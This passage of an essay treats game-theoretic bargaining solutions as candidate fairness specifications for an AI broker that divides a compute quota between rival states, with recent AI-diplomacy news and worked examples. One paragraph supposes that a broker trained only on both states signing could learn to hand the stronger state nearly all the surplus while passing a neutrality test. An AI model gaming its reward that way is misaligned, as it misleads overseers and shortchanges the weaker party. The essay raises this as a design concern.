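# Bargaining Solutions as Specifications for an Even-Handed AI Broker Between Rival States

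## An AI broker between rival states and the bargaining problem it faces

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties might divide the gains from an agreement that none of them can bring about alone. The mathematician John Nash gave it its modern form in 1950. Economists have since proposed several competing formulas, called bargaining solutions, each of which picks one agreement out of all those available. These formulas may have a new use because researchers are now sketching AI systems that would propose deals between people, companies and eventually states, and such systems need some definition of a good deal.

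A broker is a third party, here an AI system, that proposes agreements to two parties but cannot enforce them. Suppose two rival states, A and B, have accepted a cap on the computing power they use to train AI models and must now divide the permitted amount. The broker hears from both states and proposes a split. If either state refuses, there is no deal.

### What a broker does

A state's own adviser works for that state and succeeds when the state does well. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation, described AI in this role on 27 November 2026. He told reporters that one can load data into a neural network, ask what an agreement, such as a diplomatic one, would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the output, according to *ИИ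 помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Dmitriev spoke of agreements in general. In *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною*, the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна linked his remarks to the peace talks with Ukraine, which is a plausible reading but the outlet's own.

A system that redrafts a deal to suit one side, at that side's request, is not a broker. There is nothing improper in using such a system, since foreign ministries have always employed people to do the same job.

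*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of design proposals from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the neutral role. In its sketch of automated negotiation, each side has an AI delegate that reads the side's documents, asks its principal about unclear preferences, and chooses a negotiating strategy. Its developers train it to get results that the principal would consider good. A mediator works between the delegates. A trusted third party runs it or, where the stakes are higher, it runs on cryptographically secure and transparent code. It can receive private information from each side without revealing it to the other. It searches for deals that all parties will view favourably and proposes them to the delegates, who report back to their principals. Dmitriev's assistant is a delegate in this scheme, and the broker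 is the mediator.

Forethought sketches verification and arbitration as separate technologies. A verifier checks whether the parties are keeping a deal they have already made, if necessary by examining sensitive records that it cannot disclose to the counterparty. For a compute quota, it would have to establish how much training each state had done, but it would not need to judge whether the split was a good one. An arbitrator issues enforceable rulings on disputes. In Forethought's version, the parties agree in advance to send disputes to an AI adjudicator, and remedies such as the release of money from escrow can then follow automatically, with courts as a last resort. Two nuclear-armed states have no such court above them. A broker between them can rely only on the appeal of its proposals, so it has to offer each state something at least as good as walking away.

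### Where things stand in 2026

The most prominent AI talks between rival powers are not yet about dividing anything. The United States and China agreed on an intergovernmental AI dialogue around a summit in Beijing in May 2026. After another summit in September, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments planned to share methods for testing models and to open a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that when the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details.

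Some analysts want to keep the dialogue this modest. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argued that the two sides should regularly exchange technical practices without trading concessions. They were responding to Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who had suggested agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. A compute quota would be an agreement of this kind, but it is hypothetical and further from current diplomacy than the talk of guardrails might suggest.

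No formula for dividing gains could have helped a broker at the first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, because the parties had not settled what they were bargaining over. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls on chips lifted. As Singer (2026) put it in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

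AI tools already exist for people who prepare peace talks, and so does training in how to use them. In September 2026 the Conflux Center, with the Open Knowledge Foundation, offered an online course on AI in conflict resolution for staff of bodies such as the United Nations, the African Union and the EU. The foundation's newsletter announcing the course, *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026), presents AI as a support in a field where human judgment "remains irreplaceable". No government is publicly reported to have let an AI system set the terms of a settlement with a rival, though governments rarely publish how they write their drafts.

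### Why "be neutral" is not yet a specification

Forethought wants developers to train the mediator "to help all parties reach fair and desired outcomes" but doesn't define "fair". That is reasonable in a sketch, but a developer building the system would need a definition almost immediately. The instruction to be neutral provides neither a signal that scores one proposal above another, which training requires, nor a criterion by which two competent testers would reach the same verdict on the same proposal, which testing requires.

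Part of what "even-handed" means can be tested. A tester can give the broker the same case twice, the second time with everything that was true of A now true of B and the reverse, and check that the proposed shares swap as well. If they don't, the broker is biased towards a name. The test takes little effort and is worth running many times, but it leaves most of the question of even-handedness open, as a small example shows.

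Suppose A values a collapse of the talks the same as a 0.4 share of the quota, while B, which has fewer chips of its own, values it the same as a 0.2 share. One broker proposes equal shares of 0.5. Another divides the surplus equally, meaning the amount that agreement adds to what the two states would have anyway. The surplus is 1 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.4, so this broker proposes 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both brokers pass the label test. B will object that the second proposal rewards A for being strong, and A will object that the equal split gives B a gain of 0.3 and A a gain of 0.1.

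Acceptance by both parties is an obvious training signal, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Each state prefers any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 to no agreement. A model rewarded whenever both sides sign could therefore learn to give the better-placed state nearly the whole surplus every time without losing any reward, and it would still pass the label test. Human raters could instead judge which proposals look fair, but neither state could inspect the definition of fairness they used, and raters in the two capitals would probably disagree.

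According to Forethought, the security that high-stakes negotiation needs is not possible today, and neither is the level of neutrality that its full version of AI arbitration would require. Forethought suggests starting with questions like how to set an office thermostat. These other obstacles mostly concern building a secure, impartial system and convincing people that it is one. The lack of a definition of even-handedness is a more basic difficulty, since without a stated target there is nothing to verify. A bargaining solution might provide that definition.

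### The basic concepts

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes how Nash modelled a negotiation. The modeller lists every agreement the parties could make, determines what happens if they make none, and finds how much each party values each of these outcomes. The modeller then drops the physical details of the outcomes and keeps only the pairs of values.

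The values are utilities, which are numbers that represent how much a party values each outcome and are defined by its choices involving gambles. If A's utility is 0 for none of the quota and 1 for all of it, its utility for half is the probability p at which A is indifferent between getting half for certain and a gamble that yields the whole quota with probability p and nothing otherwise. If that probability is 0.5, and A's utility for every other fraction of the quota also equals that fraction, A's utility is linear. If A prefers the sure half until p reaches 0.7, its utility for half is 0.7 and A is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average.

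The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. If we multiply all of A's utilities by 2 and add 3, the new numbers represent the same preferences. So if A's utility rises by 0.3 and B's by 0.2, we can't conclude that A has gained more. The gains of 0.1 and 0.3 in the example above were amounts of compute, which don't measure how much each state cares about them.

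The theory also assumes that each party has a single, consistent set of preferences, but ministries within one state may rank the same outcomes differently. The preferences must also be expressed as numerical utilities. In Kıbrıs's example of a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it, finding the two sides' utilities would take an empirical study. Kıbrıs does not carry out that study, but a broker would have to.

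The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that the parties could get from an available agreement, including agreements to hold a lottery. For example, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the movies can agree to toss a coin, which gives each of them an expected utility equal to the average of their utilities from the two outings. Because lotteries are allowed, the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. States seldom settle security questions by lottery, but they can get the same effect by making terms depend on events that neither state controls.

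The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. Either party can bring it about alone by refusing, whereas any other point requires both to consent. An agreement must therefore give each party at least what it could get by refusing, a requirement called the participation constraint. For rival states, "no agreement" might mean the status quo, an arms race or a war, and which of these is used as the disagreement point can greatly change the solution. The feasible set and the disagreement point together make up a bargaining problem.

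An agreement is Pareto efficient when no other agreement makes one party better off and neither worse off. A treaty that gave each state 0.4 of the quota and left 0.2 unused would fail this condition, because the states could divide the remainder. This assumes that each state cares only about its own share, which may well be untrue of rivals. If each fears the other's training runs more than it values its own, both could prefer a smaller total.

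The ideal point pairs the most that each party could get from any agreement the other would still accept. If A's fallback is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, A can get at most 0.8, which leaves B its 0.2, and B can get at most 0.6, which leaves A its 0.4. The ideal point is therefore (0.8, 0.6). No agreement can reach it, because the two numbers add up to 1.4 and the quota is only 1. Some solutions still use it as a measure of what each side could reasonably aspire to.

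### The compute quota as a picture

In the simplest version of the quota problem, A and B divide a quota of size 1, with A receiving x and B receiving 1 − x. Both utilities are linear, so A's is x and B's is 1 − x, and both are 0 if the talks fail. With A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, giving everything to A is the point (1, 0) and giving everything to B is the point (0, 1). The other divisions form the straight line between these points, and every point on the line is efficient. Wasteful agreements and lotteries that include failure lie below the line. For instance, an even chance of an equal split or failure is worth 0.25 to each state. The feasible set is therefore a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the ideal point, (1, 1), lies outside it.

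If the fallbacks change to 0.4 and 0.2, the line stays where it was, but the region both states would accept shrinks to a triangle with corners at (0.4, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6).

Kıbrıs draws the same large triangle for the simplest version of the tariff negotiation. Every rule in that survey must give the two cases the same solution, because the solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. Economists call this property welfarism, and some object to it. The objection has some force for states, because past promises, legal title and responsibility for the quarrel do not affect the solution unless they change how a party values the outcomes or what happens when talks fail.

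### Solutions and axioms

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem, including lopsided ones. The leading candidates are the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions. An axiom is a property that such a rule may have or lack. A rule satisfies Pareto efficiency if it always picks an efficient agreement, and symmetry if it gives identical utilities to parties in identical positions. These two axioms alone fix the answer at x = 1/2 in the large triangle, but not in less regular problems, where the candidates can pick different outcomes.

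A typical theorem in the field shows that exactly one rule satisfies a certain list of axioms. This appeals to a developer because two states that would never agree on a split might still agree on some of the properties a split should have, and a tester can check many of those properties by changing the inputs and seeing what the broker proposes. The label test, for example, checks an axiom that Kıbrıs calls anonymity. Kıbrıs also cautions that an axiom need not be desirable in every application, so someone still has to justify each one for the case at hand.

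That argument depends on what the rule is for. According to Kıbrıs, Nash meant his rule as a prediction of what bargainers will agree on, and a prediction is judged by how well it describes real negotiations. Others read the same formula as a prescription, like an arbitrator's recommendation, and judge it by whether the agreements it yields are good. The meaning of the axioms also depends on the reading. Symmetry amounts to an assumption that the parties have equal bargaining power if the rule is a prediction, but it can express a decision not to reward the better haggler if the rule is a prescription.

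A broker recommends a settlement, but it must also consider whether the states will accept it. Each state will compare the proposal with what it expects to win by bargaining directly, and may turn down a fair offer because it expects to do better by holding out. If past treaties don't match a formula, that is strong evidence that the formula predicts agreements poorly. It is much weaker evidence that a broker shouldn't aim for what the formula recommends, unless the mismatch shows that states would refuse it.

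## The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions

When both states value the quota linearly and get nothing if the talks fail, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each state half. The utilitarian solution allows any division, including an equal one, because the two utilities always add up to 1. The rules recommend different divisions once the states value compute differently.

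Suppose that A's utility is still x but B's is 2√(1 − x), and both utilities are still 0 without an agreement. The first half of the quota is now worth more to B than the second, since half gives B a utility of 1.41 and the whole gives it 2. B is risk-averse because it prefers half for certain to an even chance of everything or nothing, which is worth only 1. The factor 2 only sets the units of B's utility, but it changes which agreement two of the four rules select. On a graph, the efficient agreements form a curve that bulges outwards between (0, 2), where B has everything, and (1, 0), where A does. The ideal point is (1, 2).

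Let u and v be the utilities that an agreement gives A and B, and let (d₁, d₂) be the disagreement point. A's gain is u − d₁ and B's is v − d₂. In the example, the disagreement point is (0, 0), so the gains equal the utilities.

### The Nash solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposed the agreement with the largest product of gains, (u − d₁)(v − d₂), among those that neither party would refuse. For the quota, this product is x · 2√(1 − x). It peaks at the same x as its square, 4x²(1 − x), whose slope is zero when 2x = 3x². So A gets two-thirds of the quota, and the utilities are 0.667 and 1.155.

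All the points with the same product of gains lie on a hyperbola. The Nash solution is the point where the feasible set touches the furthest of these curves from the disagreement point that it can reach. A small transfer of compute at that point raises one state's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. For example, moving another 0.01 of the quota to A would raise A's utility and lower B's by about 1.5% each. At an equal split, the same move would raise A's by 2% and lower B's by only 1%. The underlying idea of fairness is that a concession is due when it helps one party proportionately more than it hurts the other. Percentage changes in gains don't depend on the units of utility, so applying this idea doesn't require comparing A's utility with B's.

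Nash lists trade between two states among the situations the theory covers, but in his worked example two people, Bill and Jack, barter possessions such as a book, a ball, a pen and a knife. The swap that maximizes the product of their gains gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Each person's utility is measured in arbitrary units, so this doesn't mean that Bill did better. If they could also pay each other in money, and each valued money linearly, the solution would give both the same money profit.

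Four axioms characterise the Nash solution: efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. Scale invariance requires that changing the units or zero of a party's utility leave the chosen agreement unchanged. Contraction independence requires that removing options that were not chosen leave the choice unchanged. Most economists call this axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the newer name because the older one presupposes that the removed options are irrelevant.

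Nash proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof shows that any rule satisfying them must pick the Nash outcome. Kıbrıs gives the following version.

1. Rescale the utilities. Set both disagreement utilities to 0 and choose units in which the Nash outcome is (1, 1). In the example, this means dividing A's utility by 0.667 and B's by 1.155. By scale invariance, the new units don't change the agreement that the rule picks.
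2. Show that no feasible pair now adds up to more than 2. Suppose one did. The feasible set is convex, so it would contain the whole line from that pair to (1, 1), and points on the line close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. But (1, 1) has the largest product available, so there is no such pair.
3. Enclose the feasible set in a symmetric triangle. Because of step 2, it fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Treat this triangle as a bargaining problem in its own right. The two parties have identical positions in it, so symmetry and efficiency force the rule to pick (1, 1).
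4. Apply contraction independence. Shrink the triangle back to the real feasible set. The point (1, 1) is still there, and only options that the rule did not choose have gone, so the rule must pick (1, 1) again.

Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into 0.667 and 1.155. Nash's original proof encloses the set in a square instead of a triangle, but the reasoning is the same.

Step 4 is the controversial one. Many of the agreements in the triangle are impossible. For example, its corner (2, 0) would give A the equivalent of 1.33 quotas. In the rescaled units, A can get at most 1.5 and B at most 1.73, so shrinking the triangle to the possible agreements cuts A's best case by more than B's. Under contraction independence, the rule can't respond to that difference. Thomson notes that Luce and Raiffa criticised the axiom in 1957 for applying even when removing agreements favours one party, and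 that Nash had expressed misgivings in 1953.

Nash originally argued that two people who would accept (1, 1) as fair with the whole triangle available should be willing to promise not to pursue anything outside the smaller set. This argument is fairly persuasive when the larger set was once on offer, but less so when it was only constructed for a proof.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, offered a rule that does respond to each party's best case. If (m₁, m₂) is the ideal point, the solution is the best agreement at which

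(u − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (v − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

Each party thus gets the same fraction of the largest gain available to it. On the graph, the solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point.

With an ideal point of (1, 2), the Kalai–Smorodinsky condition for the quota is x = 2√(1 − x)/2, or x = √(1 − x). Squaring gives x² + x − 1 = 0, whose positive root is 0.618. A's utility is then 0.618 and B's is 1.236, so each state gets 61.8% of its maximum. This solution is fair in the sense that both states fall short of their maximum in equal proportion. Under the Nash solution, A gets 66.7% of its maximum and B gets 57.7%.

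The outcome depends on how those hopes are defined. A variant that Kıbrıs attributes to Kalai and Rosenthal takes each party's maximum over all feasible agreements, including those the other would refuse. In the earlier linear example, with fallbacks of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, the standard rule gives A 0.6 and the variant gives A 0.571.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, if new options appear and A's best case stays the same, B must not end up worse off, and the same holds with A and B swapped.

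The Nash solution lacks this property. In a different problem, the efficient agreements run in straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and on to (1, 0). The problem is symmetric, so the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Suppose a better way of sharing research results adds the point (1, 0.7) and every mixture of it with the old options. Neither state's best case changes, and for any given utility for A, B can get at least as much as before. But the product of the two utilities is now largest at (1, 0.7), so B's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises both states' utilities to 0.769.

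The uniqueness proof expands a small problem to the real one, whereas Nash's shrinks a large one. We rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is then (k, k), where k is 0.618 in the quota example. The quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so a rule that satisfies the axioms must pick (k, k) in it. It also lies inside the real feasible set and has the same ideal point. When we expand it to the real set, individual monotonicity guarantees that neither party's utility falls below k. Since (k, k) is efficient in the real set, no other point there gives both parties at least k, so the rule must still pick (k, k). Kıbrıs adds that the proof needs monotonicity only for expansions that leave the whole ideal point unchanged, as Roth noted in 1979.

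The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up contraction independence, as the triangle in Nash's proof shows. In the triangle, it and the Nash solution are both (1, 1). The real feasible set is smaller and still contains (1, 1), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts in B's favour because the shrinking lowers A's best possible payoff more than B's. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* points out that independence and monotonicity are incompatible for rules that satisfy the other standard axioms, so a broker's specification cannot require both.

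Mariotti argues in *Fair Bargains* that sensitivity to best cases can also make a solution less fair. He agrees with the economist Ken Binmore that Nash's axioms don't make sense as criteria for fair arbitration, but defends the Nash solution on another ground. His defence concerns an arbitrator who thinks the parties' utilities are comparable in principle but doesn't know the right units. A minimal test of fairness, named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, ignores which party is which. An outcome fails if some available alternative would give more both to whoever is better off and to whoever is worse off, even if the parties swap places. In Mariotti's example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails because it gives the parties 0.779 and 0.692 when they could have had 0.725 and 0.8.

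The Nash solution always passes the test, because any alternative that raised both figures would have a larger product. Mariotti proves that it is the only scale-invariant rule that always passes. This supports the Nash solution as a standard of fairness better than the original axioms do, but only while the units are unknown. Mariotti accepts that an arbitrator who knew how the parties' gains compared should use that knowledge.

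### The egalitarian solution

Using such knowledge means treating utilities as amounts of something. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a divide in bargaining theory between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which treat utilities as numbers without meaning of their own, and the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which treat them as concrete quantities, such as willingness to pay.

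The egalitarian solution is the best agreement at which both parties gain equally, so that u − d₁ = v − d₂. On the graph, it is the last feasible point on the 45-degree line rising from the disagreement point. For the quota, this requires x = 2√(1 − x). Squaring gives x² + 4x − 4 = 0, whose positive root is 0.828. Both states get a utility of 0.828, but A gets 82.8% of the compute and B only 17.2%, because on this scale B values its first units of compute so highly that a small share gives it the same utility as A. The solution is fair in the sense that both parties benefit equally from a deal that needed their consent, even if their shares of compute are very unequal.

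Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied the wider family of rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. The egalitarian rule is the member with a ratio of one to one. Symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, translation invariance and strong monotonicity characterise it. Translation invariance means that shifting the zero of a party's utility does not affect which agreement is chosen, though changing the units may. Strong monotonicity requires that neither party lose when new options appear, regardless of how those options change either party's best possible outcome.

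Strong monotonicity is attractive for a broker because no state then has a reason to hide or block a useful option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks this property. Suppose both states value compute linearly, but A's data centres can use at most half the quota. The ideal point is (0.5, 1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A one-third and B two-thirds. If A then builds enough data centres to use the whole quota, each state gets half. B loses a sixth of the quota even though every old option is still available, so it has a reason to obstruct the construction. The egalitarian solution gives each state half both before and after.

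The uniqueness proof resembles Kalai and Smorodinsky's. We can shift both utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), and call the egalitarian outcome (e, e). The square with corners (0, 0), (e, 0), (e, e) and (0, e) lies inside the feasible set. By symmetry and weak efficiency, the rule must pick (e, e) in the square. By strong monotonicity, neither party can get less when the square expands to the full set. If (e, e) is efficient in the full set, no other feasible outcome gives both parties at least e, so the rule must pick (e, e) there too.

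Sometimes (e, e) is efficient only in the weak sense that no agreement makes both parties better off. Suppose a rule then gave A more than e. We could enlarge the feasible set slightly so that its egalitarian outcome was efficient and gave A a little more than e but less than the rule had given A before. By the first part of the proof, the rule would have to pick this new outcome. A would then lose from an expansion of the feasible set, violating strong monotonicity.

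Because the egalitarian solution is only weakly efficient, it can leave a good deal of compute unused. Suppose again that utilities are linear, and that B has enough electricity to use only 0.3 of the quota. The egalitarian solution gives each state 0.3 and leaves 0.4 idle, although A could use it without making B worse off. A lexicographic version restores efficiency by letting A keep gaining after B has reached its limit, so A gets 0.7. But if B then builds enough power stations to use the whole quota, A's share falls to 0.5. This violates strong monotonicity, because A loses even though the set of feasible outcomes has grown.

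Scale invariance is the main property the egalitarian rule lacks. If B's utility were √(1 − x) instead of 2√(1 − x), the rule would give A 0.618 rather than 0.828, even though B's preferences would be the same.

### The utilitarian solution

The utilitarian solution maximises the total u + v. Geometrically, it is the last point of the feasible set touched by a line of constant u + v, which slopes downwards at 45 degrees, as that line moves outwards. If the line last touches the set along a whole edge, as in the linear problem, every point on that edge is a solution and the designer must add a tie-breaking rule.

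For the quota, the total is x + 2√(1 − x), and its slope is 1 − 1/√(1 − x). The slope is 0 at x = 0 and negative everywhere else, so the total is largest when A gets nothing. A's utility is then 0 and B's is 2, for a total of 2, compared with 1.914 under an equal split. This seemingly extreme result follows from the units. Compute adds 1 to A's utility per unit of quota and at least 1 to B's, so moving compute from B to A never increases the total.

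The utilitarian rule counts a given gain equally whoever receives it. Someone with an even chance of being A or B would choose the same agreement, provided they trusted that the two parties' utilities were measured in comparable units. The rule can leave one party bearing all the losses, because it allows a large loss to one whenever the other gains slightly more.

The economist Roger Myerson characterised the rule in 1981 with an axiom about timing. If a coin toss next month will decide which of two bargaining problems the states face, they can use the rule to agree on a plan for both cases now, or wait for the toss and apply it then. The axiom requires that the rule always give each state the same expected utility either way. An efficient rule that satisfies this axiom must maximise a weighted sum of utilities, and symmetry makes the weights equal. This is because an efficient plan trades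 A's utility against B's at the same rate in both cases. If the rates differed, A could take more in the case where its gains reduce B's utility less, B could take more in the other, and both would expect to be better off.

The utilitarian solution violates scale invariance, both forms of monotonicity and the participation constraint. In the example, A is no worse off than without a deal, but it has no reason to sign one. If A could secure 0.4 of the quota without an agreement, the rule would still give it nothing, because the disagreement point doesn't appear in the formula. Kıbrıs notes that a designer can fix this by restricting the choice to agreements that both parties would accept. A would then get exactly 0.4. The relative utilitarian solution first rescales each party's utility to run from 0 to 1, which removes the dependence on units.

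### Comparing the rules

The next table sets the properties beside the results. It assumes the standard form of each rule, without the repairs mentioned above.

| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | yes | yes | weak form only | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes, apart from ties |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no | no |
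| Contraction independence | yes | no | yes | yes, apart from ties |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes | no |
| Strong monotonicity | no | no | yes | no |
| Participation constraint | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Depends on the disagreement point | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A's share in the example | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.828 | 0 |
| Utilities of A and B | 0.667, 1.155 | 0.618, 1.236 | 0.828, 0.828 | 0, 2 |

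Counting the "yes" entries would be a poor way to choose a solution, because the egalitarian solution does well by that measure but can't produce a proposal until someone has established how a gain to one state compares with a gain to the other. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't need that comparison, and their answers in the example differ by only 0.05.

The Nash solution is also related to the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which both compare the parties' utilities. In the rescaled units of Nash's proof, the Nash solution (1, 1) gives the parties equal gains and has the largest total, so it is also the egalitarian and the utilitarian solution. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim that Nash's rule is a compromise between the other two that leans utilitarian. The Nash share can still be closer to the egalitarian share,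 as in the quota example, where the Nash share is 0.667, the egalitarian share is 0.828 and the utilitarian share is 0.

All four rules need more than each state's ranking of the possible divisions. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969, as Kıbrıs recounts, that if a rule for two parties must give the same agreement under every rescaling that preserves their rankings, including uneven ones, either one party always gets everything or the talks always fail. In the linear quota problem, replacing A's utility u with u² and B's utility v with 1 − (1 − v)² preserves both states' rankings and leaves the feasible set as the same triangle, but it moves the point for an equal split from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75). A rule that gives the same agreement before and after must pick a point that doesn't move, and the only such points are the triangle's three corners. A broker therefore has to learn how each state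 values gambles, or something equally informative, before it can apply any of these rules.

### Symmetry and bargaining weights

Symmetry is the only one of these axioms that formally requires neutrality, but it constrains a rule only when the bargaining problem is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two parties' utilities leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged. In the quota example, A can get at most 1 and B at most 2, and the curve stays asymmetric even if we rescale both maxima to 1. Symmetry alone would therefore permit any division here. Real states with different economies, fallbacks and attitudes to risk will almost never face an exactly symmetric problem.

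Anonymity, the axiom behind the label test, is somewhat stronger because it applies to every problem, but a rule that always favours the better-placed state can still satisfy it.

Symmetry is a strong requirement only in combination with other axioms. In Nash's proof, contraction independence implies that the solution to a symmetric triangle is also the solution to an asymmetric problem inside it. Without symmetry, the other axioms rule out very little bias. Kıbrıs describes a dictatorial rule that always gives one named party the most it can get and leaves the other at its disagreement utility. This rule violates symmetry, but it is scale invariant, contraction independent and strongly monotonic. It also respects the participation constraint and is efficient in a problem like the compute quota.

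The weighted Nash solutions lie between the dictatorial rule and Nash's. They maximise (u − d₁)^p (v − d₂)^(1 − p), where p, between 0 and 1, represents A's bargaining power. According to Kıbrıs, these are the rules that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, and p = 1/2 gives the ordinary Nash solution.

For the quota example, the weighted solution is x = 2p/(1 + p). A weight of 1/4 gives A 0.4 of the quota, 1/3 gives it half, and 3/4 gives it 0.857. By choosing p, a designer can obtain any division, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky share (p = 0.447) and the egalitarian share (p = 0.707). So "the broker maximises a weighted Nash product" means very little until the designer has published the weights and justified them without reference to the result. The later *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) applies contraction independence only between problems in which each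 party's maximum achievable utility is the same. The resulting rules maximise weighted products of utilities, each divided by that party's maximum, and the outcome can respond to shifts in bargaining power.

Unequal weights are more realistic when the rule is used to predict an agreement and one state bargains from greater strength. When the rule is used to recommend an agreement, equal weights cancel only the differences in power that the fallbacks and the feasible set don't already reflect.

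### The objection that only utilities count

All four rules are welfarist, so their solutions depend only on the utility pairs. If those pairs stayed the same, the solutions would not change if B planned to use its compute for medical research and A for weapons design, or if A had promised in an earlier treaty to stay below a third of the total.

The economist John Roemer raised this objection to using bargaining theory as a theory of justice in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). The philosopher T. M. Scanlon disputed several of Roemer's axioms but accepted the conclusion. In *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), Scanlon argues that principles of justice must consider which goods people are distributing, as well as the utility those goods produce. He thinks that a strong preference is a weak basis for a claim, and that a better one is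 an interest everyone recognises, such as food, education or the freedom to practise a religion. In his view, a just society protects religious freedom for all but doesn't compensate people whose religion is burdensome. Scanlon was writing about citizens, but the point also applies to states. A rival state can assess the claim "we need this compute to keep the power grid secure", but not "we would get a great deal of utility from it".

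De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, shows that different economic problems can look identical when described only in utilities. In one problem, two people who care only about their expected winnings can each get up to $4. In another, the first person can get up to $16 but values money by its square root. In a third, they share four apples and four bananas. All three produce the same triangle of utilities, so the Nash solution is (2, 2) in each. Each person gets $2 in the first problem, they get $4 and $2 in the second, and each gets two apples and two bananas in the third. Nash's symmetry axiom applies to all three problems, although only the first is plainly symmetric in what the parties stand to receive.

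*Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (Roemer, 1990) restates Nash's axioms in terms of goods and lotteries instead of utilities, and shows that they then constrain a solution much less. Suppose each of a finite number of bargaining problems is assigned an efficient outcome, and the assignments don't directly contradict an axiom. Roemer proves that some rule satisfies all the axioms and produces exactly those outcomes. This makes it difficult to certify a broker by testing it, because however many of its proposals were consistent with the axioms, its next proposal could still be almost anything.

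De Clippel replies that the restated axioms again leave only the Nash solution if we add a technical condition and a modest requirement that the outcome not depend on how the parties rank unavailable alternatives. In the quota talks, for instance, A's feelings about receiving one and a half quotas should make no difference. The exclusive focus on utilities then follows from the axioms instead of being assumed. The corresponding result for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution holds only if the parties may bargain over several goods, so it doesn't cover bargaining over a compute quota alone.

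The reply answers only the mathematical part of Roemer's objection. It doesn't show that medical research and weapons design should be treated alike, or that an old promise should be ignored. People also may not bargain as the theory assumes. In the laboratory, Navarro and Veszteg's *On welfarism and scale invariance* (2025) found that bargaining outcomes generally stayed the same when the zero of the utility scale changed, but not when its units changed. It also found little support for the classic utility-based solutions.

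A designer can account for rights and promises before applying a formula, either by excluding agreements that would violate a treaty from the feasible set or by setting the disagreement point at what each state is entitled to. Either method would make the broker sensitive to history, but only to the history that both states accept. When rivals disagree about who broke which promise, as they often do, a rule that ignores the past has an advantage because neither state has to concede the other's version of events before talks can begin.

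## Comparing one state's gains with another's

Even if both states accept that only utilities count, the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions require comparing A's gains with B's, and the choices that define each state's utility don't provide a way to do that.

### Why gambles give no common unit

In the running example, B is indifferent between half the quota for certain and a 71% chance of the whole, so half is worth 71% as much to B as the whole. B's choices among gambles over its own share let us compare B's gains with each other, but not with A's gains.

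A common unit has to come from somewhere else. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) counts a group's utilities as comparable exactly when they are all denominated in a single unit. Money is the obvious candidate. Rachmilevitch describes the case in which a party's utility is v(x) + t, where t is its wealth and v(x) is what it would pay for its share x. Both parties' gains are then amounts of money, which a broker can add together or make equal.

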